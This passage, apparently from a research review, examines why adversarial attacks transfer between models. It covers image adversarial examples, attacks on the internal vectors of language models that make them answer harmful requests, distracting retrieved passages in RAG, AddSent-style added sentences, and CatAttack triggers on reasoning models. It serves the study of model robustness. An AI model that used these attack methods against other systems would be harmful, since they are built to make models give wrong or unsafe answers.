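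Goodfellow and colleagues tested how far the linear account goes by altering images of digits to fool a deep network, then showing the same images to two simpler models. When the deep network and a linear model both misread a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For a model built from units that respond only near particular points, the figure was 54.3%, which is still far above chance because there are nine wrong digits to choose from. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant proportion of the shared mistakes, but not all of them.

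They also combined twelve networks that differed only in their random choices during training. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on inputs changed to fool all twelve networks together and 87.9% on inputs changed to fool just one of them. AddAny strings tuned on a single BiDAF model transferred much less well to the BiDAF ensemble.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Later work on image classifiers asked what the shared features are. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many are real patterns in the data that happen to be fragile. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1 and let *f(x)* be a feature whose average is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst small change *δ* that an attacker may make:

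$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

A *non-robust* feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it doesn't favor the shape of an ear over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They changed each picture very slightly so that an existing network assigned it to another class, and gave it that class's label. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

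When the researchers chose the new labels at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary pictures correctly. When they gave every picture of one class the same wrong label, so that learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers, it still classified 43.7% correctly. Guessing would score 10%, and normal training reached 95.3%. Only the tiny changes connected the training pictures to useful labels, so those changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the class named by the new label.

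Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on pictures relabelled this way. Attacks built on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures. Five designs is a small sample, but we would expect this result if attacks transfer through features that both networks use.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that other attacks contain no such patterns. He searched for changes that made one network give a chosen wrong label while ten others, trained from different random starts, kept the right one. With a limit on how much each pixel could change, his attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his altered pictures, a network trained on them got only 2.5% of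 ordinary pictures right, compared with 23.7% when the pictures came from the standard attack.

He also built a task with no fragile patterns to learn, in which a network had to tell black squares from white ones. One in ten training labels was wrong. A simple classifier could withstand very large changes to its input, but a network that memorised the wrong labels became easy to fool.

In their published reply, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all attacks exploit useful features. They added that a new network trained on the attacks that failed to transfer learned nothing from them, which strengthens the link between transfer and shared features. One network can therefore have some weaknesses that come from useful features and others that don't, and the kind an attacker finds depends on the search. AddAny's search does not select for or against transfer, so its strings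 may well exploit both.

### How much of the weakness two networks share

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues had earlier measured the overlap directly in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). An attack can work without pointing exactly along the gradient. If a cosine of *α* with the gradient is enough, an attacker can find up to 1/*α*² mutually perpendicular directions that work, or up to 25 for a cosine of 0.2. The more such directions two models have, the more likely they are to share some.

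For one digit-reading network, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions per image, and about 25 of them also fooled a second network. Between two convolutional networks, only about 2 of 15 directions transferred.

They also measured how far an image has to move before each model changes its label. Two networks' boundaries were on average 0.32 apart in the direction of an attack, while the first boundary was 1.64 from the image. Their attacks moved images by up to 5, far enough to cross both.

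Like AddOneSent, one of their attacks used no model. They calculated the average image of a 3 and of a 7, then shifted each test image by a fixed distance in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. This lowered a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. People could still read the digits. The three models differ in design, but each had learned to rely partly on the average difference between the classes.

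The same paper includes a case in which transfer fails. Tramèr and colleagues marked two central pixels of every digit, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A linear model cannot use this mark because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic model can multiply the two and identify the digit every time. Without the mark, attacks transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. With the mark, small changes could still fool each model, but the changes that fooled one did not fool the other. Training on the same images is therefore not enough to give two models the same weakness if they use different features.

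### Models trained on different examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ran the opposite test, changing the training examples but keeping the task the same. They split MNIST's training images into two halves of 30,000. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half, and a third network, with the same layer sizes as the first, on the second half. The table shows how often images altered to fool the first network also fooled the other two.

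| Network tested | Smallest changes that fool the first network | Changes enlarged to a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| Same half, different layer sizes | 26.2% | 98% |
| Other half, same layer sizes | 5.9% | 43% |
| Either network, random noise of similar size | 2.4–2.6% | 2.7–2.8% |

The attacks worked better than noise even on the network trained on none of the same images, as this view predicts. But they worked much better on the network trained on the same images, although its layers were different. Sharing training examples mattered more here than sharing a design, which fits the shared-data view.

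The test only partly separates the two views, because both halves come from one collection and share any oddities it has. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* comes closer to a real test, since its film-review triggers also worked on a classifier trained on a different collection of reviews. But the two collections probably share many associations between words and ratings. Jia and Liang's sixteen systems cannot provide such a test because they were all trained on SQuAD.

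### From pixels to words

The linear account assumes that an attacker can move an input a short distance in any direction. An attacker can do this with pixels but not with words, because replacing a word moves its vector a large distance to one of a limited number of points. The available moves may not be close to the most damaging direction.

Having only a few words to choose from can prevent transfer even between very similar models. Suppose the most damaging directions for two models are 20° apart, (1, 0) for model 1 and (0.94, 0.34) for model 2. An attack that changes pixels could follow model 1's direction exactly and would keep 94% of its effect on model 2. But suppose the attacker has only two replacement words, which move the input by (1, −3) and (0.9, 0.5). The first word does slightly more harm to model 1 (1 versus 0.9), so the attacker chooses it. Its effect on model 2 is 0.94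 − 1.02, or about −0.1, so it does no harm there, although the second word would have harmed both models.

Attacks can still transfer between models when inputs are discrete. Tramèr and colleagues repeated their class-average test on programs that detect malicious phone apps from 1,000 yes-or-no features. Changing an average of fewer than ten features lowered accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

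Results for text classifiers fit parts of the account. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* reports that attacks transfer better between models of the same type than between types, as similar features would produce. Transfer between two types can also be stronger in one direction than the other. This could happen because the models' gradients can differ in size, even though the angle between them is the same in both directions. BERT models resisted attacks from other types better than the rest, possibly because of their pretraining or because they split text into different units.

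Evidence from machine translation is less favourable to this view. *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (2020) tested models of different designs, trained on the same data, on a common pool of altered sentences. Of the sentences that fooled at least one model in a pair, between 10.1% and 18.2% fooled both on one dataset, and between 5.7% and 9.1% on another. For two copies of one design with different random starts, the figures were still only 25.2% and 12.4%.

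If two models fail equally often, an overlap of 25.2% means that about 40% of the sentences that fool one also fool the other, and an overlap of 5.7% means about 11%. These figures could be well above chance, because two models that each failed independently on 5% of the pool would have an overlap of less than 3%. But most successful attacks on one model did not work on another, which is a problem for both this view and the shared-data view.

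### Comparing what happens inside models

So far, the evidence for similar features comes from attacks that transfer. Researchers can also compare models' *representations*, the lists of numbers that a model computes from an input on the way to its output. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). It takes a set of inputs and records, for each model, how similar the representations of every pair of inputs are. If *K*<sub>1</sub> and *K*<sub>2</sub> are the two tables of similarities, adjusted to have an average of zero, then

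$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_1, K_2 \rangle}{\|K_1\|\,\|K_2\|}$$

This is again a cosine, now between two tables. It is close to 1 if both models treat the same inputs as alike.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small image and language models to find out what raises this measure. It generally rose with the share of training examples the two models had in common. It also rose when the images stayed the same and the labels became more alike. The labels could differ if, for example, one model learned to name the coloured shapes in a set of pictures and the other learned to name the digits. The link between overlap and similarity was strongest when both the data and the task overlapped.

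The results from Li and colleagues make the two views harder to separate, although they did not test attacks. Shared data may give models similar representations, which then lead to shared weaknesses. If so, the two views describe different stages of the same process.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that even if similar representations explain transfer, attacks on the input transfer better than attacks made directly on the representations. Separately trained models can respond to inputs in the same way but store the information in different coordinates. A change to the input then has a similar effect on both, while a change to one model's internal numbers has a different effect when applied to the other.

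They prove this for two networks that compute the same function. The first turns an input into a representation *φ(x)* and outputs *w·φ(x)*. The second rotates the representation and rotates its output weights to match, so its output is always the same. Any change to the input therefore affects both networks equally. The most damaging change to the first network's representation points along *w*, but the rotation turns it in another direction relative to the second network's weights. If *Q* is the rotation, the ratio of the effect on the second network to the effect on the first is

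$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where *θ* is the angle between *w* and *Qw*. For a random rotation, this is the cosine between two random directions. With 4,096 internal numbers, its average size is about 0.01, and half the time the attack pushes the second network the wrong way.

Gupta and colleagues then tested three kinds of trained models:

- **Image classifiers.** They trained ten networks of one design from different random starts. Changes to the pictures worked almost as well on new networks as on those used to build them. Changes to the internal layers worked much less well, except occasionally at the first layer.
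- **Language models.** Attacks on the internal vectors made the targeted models answer harmful requests but rarely worked on independently developed models. They did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model that had received different further training.
- **Models that accept images and text.** Text attacks built on two models succeeded on 14 others at rates from 0% to 100%. Earlier studies had found that image attacks do not transfer between such models. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the component that converts images into vectors for the language model, since each model converts them differently.

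The internal vectors of the 13 Llama versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. CKA distinguished these groups less well, because it was above 0.99 for the Llama versions but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. Rotating a representation leaves CKA unchanged, so a high value does not show that two models use the same coordinates.

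The proof assumes that the two networks compute exactly the same function, which guarantees that every input attack transfers. Real models agree on ordinary inputs but may disagree on strange ones, as BiDAF and Match-LSTM do on many AddAny strings. Treating images as changes to a representation also makes the theory consistent with a result that would otherwise count against it, though the researchers support this treatment by showing that attacks made after the conversion step do transfer.

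AddSent, AddAny and the triggers all change words, which every reading-comprehension system receives as input. One added sentence can fool several systems if they respond to its words in similar ways, even if their internal vectors are completely different.

Measured similarity is also an unreliable guide to transfer between language models. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that greater similarity was associated with more transfer within a model family but less transfer between families. Training meant to reduce similarity cut the success of transferred attacks to 1.1% or less on five models. However, on the one model where the researchers removed only the similarity term from the training, success still fell to zero.

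## The view that some passages distract any model

The explanations so far trace models' shared weakness to the shortcuts they learn from data or the features they come to rely on. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) instead argue that the power to distract is "an intrinsic characteristic of the passage itself" and depends little on which language model reads it.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program called the retriever finds passages that seem related to a question, and a language model answers from them. An attacker has to add the misleading sentence on SQuAD, but a RAG retriever often supplies misleading text without an attack, because it returns passages on the right topic that don't contain the answer.

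If the view is right, the same passages should rank in much the same order, from least to most distracting, for models from different developers. Passages picked for their effect on one model should also keep most of that effect when used on other models.

### Measuring the distracting effect

Amiraz and colleagues test one passage at a time. They give the model a question *q* and a passage *p* that doesn't answer it, and tell it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage has no answer. The *distracting effect* is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

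$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

They read this probability from the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so the model doesn't have to generate anything. They call a passage a hard distractor if its score is above 0.8 and a weak distractor if its score is below 0.2.

The measure counts every failure to abstain, so a model that ignores the passage and answers correctly from memory scores as high as one that takes a wrong answer from the passage. Amiraz and colleagues argue that answering from memory would affect all passages for a question alike, so they use the scores to compare passages for the same question. One of their models, Falcon-3-3B, often answers regardless of the passage, which gives most passages a high score.

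### Finding and writing distractors

The questions, about 4,700 of them, came from four public datasets. For each question, Amiraz and colleagues obtained irrelevant passages in eight ways, four by retrieving them and four by writing them. They discarded any passage that contained the correct answer or that an automatic check flagged as implying it.

The standard retriever turns the question and every Wikipedia passage into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. A variant first subtracts the vector of the correct answer, to find text related to the question but not to its answer. Amiraz and colleagues used each version with and without a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a passage together and reorders the top 20.

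Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other passages. A "modal statement" gives a wrong answer but marks it as uncertain, for example by saying that the Pyramids *may* have been built with a sloping embankment of brick, earth and sand. A "negation" mentions a wrong answer to deny it, as in "It is a common misconception that students do not pay tax on earnings". The other two kinds discuss a closely related topic or an imagined situation in which the answer would be different.

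Ordinary retrieval was the best source of distractors. For Llama-3.1-8B, the standard retriever with reranking supplied the most distracting passage, or tied for it, on 52% of questions, compared with 27% for negations and 24% for modal statements.

Better retrieval also made the irrelevant passages more distracting. Those the retriever ranked near the top had the largest effect, and reranking increased the effect among the top five. Amiraz and colleagues suggest that irrelevant passages rank highly because they fool the retriever, and that such passages tend to fool the language model too. These results support their view because the retriever's mistakes help predict the language model's, even though the two do different jobs.

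### How far the models agree

Amiraz and colleagues compared seven models from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For each pair of models, they calculated the Spearman rank correlation of the passages' distracting effects, which is 1 if the passages rank in the same order for both models and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

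| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Falcon 3B | Falcon 7B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B | | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama 70B | | | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Falcon 3B | | | | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Falcon 7B | | | | | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3B | | | | | | 0.73 |

The average correlation is 0.69 within a family and 0.59 between families. These correlations would be lower if each model reacted to passages in its own way. But a correlation of 0.59 means that one model's ranking accounts for only about a third of the variation in another's (0.59² is about 0.35), which is less than we would expect if the effect hardly depended on the model.

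The mix of passages may also inflate the correlation. Some passages barely relate to the question, while others come close to answering it. Most models can tell these extremes apart, which raises the correlation even if the models disagree about the passages in between.

### Same order, different scores

A rank correlation compares only the order of the scores. If one model gives three passages scores of 0.97, 0.90 and 0.85, and another gives them 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, the correlation is 1, even though the first model almost always answers and the second almost always abstains.

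Amiraz and colleagues print each model's scores for a few example passages, which show how far apart the levels can be. Here are five of them:

| Irrelevant passage | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Falcon 3B | Falcon 7B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later broadcast of the cartoon *One Piece* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A mistaken belief about the song "On the Road Again" | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
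| A 1987 Porsche with two airbags | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistaken origins of "Roses are red" | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Early airbag patents | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The second passage goes with a question about which film features "On the Road Again". The correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. According to the passage, many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The passage scores 0.97 on the smallest Llama and 0.04 on the largest. Falcon-3-3B answered "Smokey and the Bandit II" even when its input also included a passage with the correct answer.

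The 3-billion-parameter models were more distractible overall, but size doesn't explain every difference. The passage on "Roses are red" scores 0.09 on the smallest Llama and 0.98 on the next one up. The five passages were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how common such reversals are, though correlations of around 0.6 are low enough to allow many.

### What a distractor costs when the answer is present

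The distracting effect is defined for a model that sees only an irrelevant passage. To test what happens when the model also sees the answer, Amiraz and colleagues gave each model the correct passage alone, with a weak distractor, and with a hard one. They averaged the results over both orders of the two passages. The table gives accuracy in percent on Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries.

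| Model | Correct passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor | Points lost to the hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
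| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |

Hard distractors lower every model's accuracy more than weak ones do, so the distracting effect predicts the damage. But the table probably doesn't measure transfer. Amiraz and colleagues seem to label passages separately for each model, since they describe the passage on airbag patents as weak for only three models. If so, each model was tested on distractors selected using its own scores, much as AddSent picks the worst sentence for each system. A test of transfer would give every model the passages that were hard for one of the others and compare the drops in accuracy.

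In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the first study, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) extended the result to Gemma and Mistral models. When they put one relevant passage among four distractors, accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with hard distractors than with weak ones for all six models they tested. They also chose five passages for each question from the retriever's top 25, keeping the relevant ones and filling the remaining places with the least distracting of the others. Llama-3.3-70B then answered 3.0% of questions wrongly, compared with 9.5% when they filled those places in the retriever's order. They scored each passage with the model that would read it, so this result shows that the measure is useful but doesn't show that one model's scores would work for another.

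### Giving every model the same distractors

Two studies from 2026 chose their distractors without reference to the models they tested. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) used BM25, a formula that ranks passages mainly by the words they share with the question, and removed any passage that contained the answer. They mixed these hard distractors with harmless filler and one correct passage in inputs of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy fell for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B on all four datasets. Most of the fall came while hard distractors were still a small share of the filler. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, 58% of the total loss had occurred by the time they made up 10% of it.

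Their explanation starts from attention, the step in which a language model weighs the words of its input. The weights add up to 1, so any weight on a distractor leaves less for the correct passage. Let *p* be the proportion of hard distractors. Let Δ<sub>e</sub> and Δ<sub>h</sub> be how far the attention scores of the filler and of the hard distractors fall below the correct passage's score. In a long input, the attention *α* on the correct passage is then approximately

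$$\alpha(p) \approx \frac{\alpha(0)}{1 + p\,(e^{\Delta_e - \Delta_h} - 1)}$$

If the gap Δ<sub>e</sub> − Δ<sub>h</sub> is 4, the exponential is about 55. The correct passage then keeps about 16% of its original attention when 10% of the distractors are hard, and about 2% when all of them are. The formula applies to any model that uses this form of attention, which may be one reason text that resembles the question distracts so many models. But the two Δs depend on the model's weights as well as the passage, so the formula doesn't imply that every model will be equally distracted.

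Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They had a language model write a hard distractor for each question and gave the same distractors to all seven models. The table compares four of the models on two sets of questions with no distractor, a random document, and a hard distractor.

| Model | MultihopRAG: none | Random | Hard | SealQA: none | Random | Hard |
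|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 51.2 | 41.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 | 60.4 | 53.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 65.0 | 60.0 | 28.0 | 54.4 | 50.2 | 41.5 |

The hard distractors lowered every model's score on both sets, but by very different amounts. Gemini lost 51 points on MultihopRAG and less than 2 on SealQA, while gpt-oss lost about 5 on MultihopRAG and about 23 on SealQA. Which of the two is more distractible therefore depends on the questions. On MultihopRAG, random documents hurt DeepSeek-R1 more than hard distractors did, while the other models were hurt more by hard distractors.

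These are totals over whole datasets, so they don't show how the models would rank individual passages. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the view that a passage's power to distract barely depends on the model. Amiraz and colleagues found agreement among seven models, but none were reasoning models, so the agreement may not extend to that kind.

### Do the same passages help every model?

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested whether a passage that helps one model also helps others. They counted a passage as useful to a model if the model answered correctly with it and incorrectly without any passage. Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen3 models each did best with their own useful passages, second best with passages chosen by people, and worst with another model's useful passages. The Qwen3 models shared more useful passages with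 each other than with Llama.

The poor transfer seems to contradict this view, but much of it may follow from the definition of a useful passage. If a model can already answer a question without a passage, no passage can count as useful to it. Llama-3.1-8B answered 36% of the Natural Questions without any passage, so its set of useful passages contains none for those questions. Qwen3-8B answered only 25% that way, so passages could still count as useful to it for some questions that Llama answered without one. The poor transfer may therefore reflect differences in what the models have memorized more than differences in how they process passages.

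### Would the passages mislead people?

Amiraz and colleagues did not test people. Trappolini and colleagues write that people can quickly skim and dismiss irrelevant passages, but they didn't test this either. Added sentences hardly misled the people in Jia and Liang's study, but those sentences were about a different subject, whereas retrieved passages are often about the right one.

The *One Piece* passage, on which all seven models scored 1.00, is an example. The question asks when the cartoon first aired on Cartoon Network, and the correct answer is April 2005. The passage says that episodes dubbed by Funimation aired there on September 29, 2007. It doesn't mention the earlier broadcasts, so a person who saw only this passage could easily give the later date. The scores vary much more, from 0.04 to 1.00, on the passage about "On the Road Again". That passage says that its film is the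 wrong one, so it should mislead a careful reader much less.

Some passages that seem to distract every model may contain correct answers. Amiraz and colleagues acknowledge that a question can have valid answers that the dataset doesn't list. A passage containing such an answer would count as irrelevant, and every model that used it would seem distracted even though it had read the passage correctly.

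Researchers could settle much of this by giving people the same passages and the same instruction to abstain. If the passages that misled models most often also misled people most often, the passages would be misleading to readers in general. If only the models agreed with each other, the cause would have to be something that models share and people don't.

### Shared training text as an alternative

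The models probably share much of their training text, because their developers draw on the same public web pages. Models that have learned the same associations between words may assign high probability to the same wrong answers. They may also have memorized the same facts and so answer the same questions when they should abstain, which could raise the correlation if it is calculated over passages from many questions.

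Shared training text would explain the correlations about as well as the view that some passages distract any model. Models in the same family agree more closely and are likely to share more training text, but they usually share much of their design too. A better test would compare models trained on separate data, as Szegedy and colleagues did with networks trained on different halves of a set of digits.

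Amiraz and colleagues showed that further training changes how much harm distractors do. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions with five passages each, then tested it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions it had not trained on. When none of the passages contained the answer, so that the model had to rely on memory, its accuracy was 39.8% before this training. It rose to 56.8% after training with ordinary retrieved passages and to 68.9% after training with the most distracting ones. The test passages were the same each time, so the improvement came from the change in the model.

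## The view that the weakness belonged to weaker models

Jia and Liang's sixteen systems all predate BERT and had no pretraining on general text. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that their failures are therefore poor evidence about later models, but that researchers have cited them as if they applied to neural networks in general. One of Bowman's examples is Linzen (2020), which uses Jia and Liang's 2017 result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

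Bowman found a similar delay in research on BERT. In a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from a 2021 conference, none studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. BERT did slightly worse than chance on one test of commonsense reasoning, but DeBERTa, a later model of the same kind, scored 96%. Bowman proposes that anyone describing a model's failure should say what kind of model it was, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model.

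### Pretrained models on the 2017 attacks

Bowman supports the argument with F1 scores for three systems:

| System | SQuAD | AddSent | Points lost to AddSent | AddOneSent | Points lost to AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble (2017) | 81 | 39 | 42 | 50 | 31 |
| BERT-Base (2018) | 87 | 64 | 23 | 72 | 15 |
| XLNet-Base (2019) | 89 | 69 | 20 | 77 | 12 |

ReasoNet had the highest ordinary score of the sixteen systems. On these figures, two years of progress narrowed the gap between ordinary and attacked scores by about half for AddSent and about 60% for AddOneSent.

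The last two rows come from *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020), for which Zhou, Nie and colleagues trained each model ten times with different random seeds. Bowman correctly copied their averages on the two attacks, which are 63.70 and 72.33 for BERT and 69.19 and 77.20 for XLNet. Scores varied more between runs on AddSent than on ordinary SQuAD, but the standard deviation was at most 1.2 points, too little to explain the difference between the two models.

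However, the 2017 scores and the later ones don't seem to measure the same thing. Jia and Liang scored each of their 1,000 questions once. Zhou and colleagues list as many questions as the released files contain, and those files appear to mix the 1,000 original passages with altered ones (2,560 for AddSent and 787 for AddOneSent). A plain average over a whole file would include many unaltered passages, and would count every wording of the added sentence instead of only the one the model handled worst.

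The scores themselves suggest that this is what happened. Let *u* be a model's F1 on the unaltered passages and *a* its F1 on the altered ones. Plain averages would then be

$$\text{AddOneSent} = \frac{1000u + 787a}{1787} \qquad \text{AddSent} = \frac{1000u + 2560a}{3560}$$

The two reported scores give *u* = 86.0 and *a* = 55.0 for BERT, and *u* = 89.9 and *a* = 61.1 for XLNet. The values of *u* are very close to the ordinary scores that Zhou and colleagues measured separately, 87.2 and 89.3. That would be unlikely if they had scored the attacks as Jia and Liang did.

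The same calculation can be applied to DeBERTa-large, a bigger model from 2020. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) reports that the model scored 86.5 on AddSent and 89.1 on AddOneSent. Dividing the loss under AddOneSent by 0.787, the share of questions that had a sentence added, gives a comparable figure for the 2017 systems and for people. The table shows the resulting estimates, rounded to whole points.

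| Reader | F1 on unaltered passages | F1 on altered passages | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81 | 41 | 40 |
| Mnemonic Reader, ensemble | 79 | 49 | 30 |
| BERT-Base | 86 | 55 | 31 |
| XLNet-Base | 90 | 61 | 29 |
| DeBERTa-large | 93 | 84 | 9 |
| People | 93 | 88 | 4 |

By this estimate, BERT closed only about a fifth of ReasoNet's gap and XLNet a little over a quarter. The Mnemonic Reader, which had no such pretraining, lost about as many points as BERT. BERT's lead over the Mnemonic Reader was no larger on altered passages than on unaltered ones. DeBERTa-large closed about three-quarters of the gap and lost only about 5 points more than people did. Bowman's conclusion therefore fits the models of 2020 better than the two models in the original table.

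In *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019) also found similar losses in older and newer systems. They tested BERT and two older systems without pretraining, the Mnemonic Reader and R-Net, on the same questions. On answerable questions with misleading changes, many of them from AddSent, BERT's F1 fell from 82.7 to 48.8, a loss of 34 points. The Mnemonic Reader lost 35 points and R-Net lost 37.

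Training on the attack also harmed BERT the most. Zhou, Huang and Zhu trained the three systems only on examples whose meaning had changed, then tested them on examples that merely replaced words with synonyms. BERT scored 26.4, compared with 73.1 after ordinary training, while the Mnemonic Reader fell only from 67.0 to 52.0. Perhaps BERT had learned more thoroughly than the weaker systems to reject any sentence whose words differ from the question's.

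Pretraining alone doesn't protect a small model. *Power in Numbers* (2024) reports that one added sentence halved the score of ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained model. DeBERTa-large differs from BERT-Base in size, design and pretraining, so these scores can't show which difference made it more robust.

Published AddSent scores for the newest language models are hard to find. The nearest evidence is from *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), which tested gpt-3.5-turbo on several altered versions of SQuAD. One kind of alteration lowered its F1 from 80.3 to 58.4, while another lowered it only from 81.4 to 80.0.

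A high AddSent score from a current model would also be hard to interpret, because the passages, questions and correct answers have been public since 2017 and a model trained on web text may have seen them. New sentences written for new passages would be a better test.

### Tests built from one model's failures

Bowman also objects to test sets made up of examples a particular model got wrong. If a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect enough of them to build a test on which it scores zero. Similar models will also do badly on that test, however capable they are. The score is therefore weak evidence of how often any of them would fail on ordinary questions.

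Careful human readers sometimes disagree about the right answer, and a dataset usually records the majority's choice. A test made up only of questions on which one reader differed from the majority would also give that reader a score of zero.

This objection applies fully to AddAny, which searches until the target model fails. It also applies to the experiment by Bartolo and colleagues, who kept only the questions that had fooled one copy of a model. The low scores of that copy and its retrained versions reflect how the questions were chosen and are not estimates of how well the model reads.

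The objection mostly doesn't apply to AddOneSent. It is still a test meant to trick models like BiDAF and Match-LSTM, which Jia and Liang studied while designing it. But they kept the questions that the systems answered correctly, so the loss they report is an average over their whole sample.

The objection concerns absolute scores. Bowman treats whether such tests can compare models fairly as a largely separate question. Such comparisons still need some care, because the model whose failures were used to build the test starts at a disadvantage.

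### An irrelevant sentence about cats

CatAttack, the method in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, is a more recent test built from one model's failures. Rajeev and colleagues looked for text that would mislead reasoning models when added to maths problems. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so the researchers searched on DeepSeek V3 instead, and then tried what they found on DeepSeek R1.

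They sampled 2,000 problems and set aside 382 that V3 already got wrong. For each of the other 1,618, GPT-4o proposed an addition, received V3's answer, and revised the addition up to 20 times. V3 got 574 of the altered problems wrong, or 35%. R1 then failed on 114 of those 574, a transfer rate of about 20%.

The researchers also solved the altered problems on which R1 had failed. Only 60% of these still meant the same as the original, and R1 answered about 80% of that group incorrectly. If these shares hold for all 114 problems, about 55 were genuine failures, or roughly 10% of the 574. Rajeev and colleagues don't report how often R1 failed on the same 574 problems without the additions, so the attack may not have caused some of these failures.

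They then picked three input-agnostic triggers, which are additions that could go with any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" The researchers tested these on 225 randomly chosen problems, this time with a control. They ran each model six times on the original and altered problems, and estimated its ordinary error rate from ten runs per problem.

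R1's ordinary error rate was 1.5%. The savings advice multiplied it by 1.7 and the suggested answer by 2.0. The sentence about cats made no measurable difference to R1 (a factor of 1.0) and multiplied the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs by 1.24. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that adding this sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

In the headline result, R1 gave a wrong answer with at least one of the three triggers 4.5% of the time, three times its ordinary error rate of 1.5%. The Decoder's *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* reported this as 300 percent more errors, but the increase is 200%.

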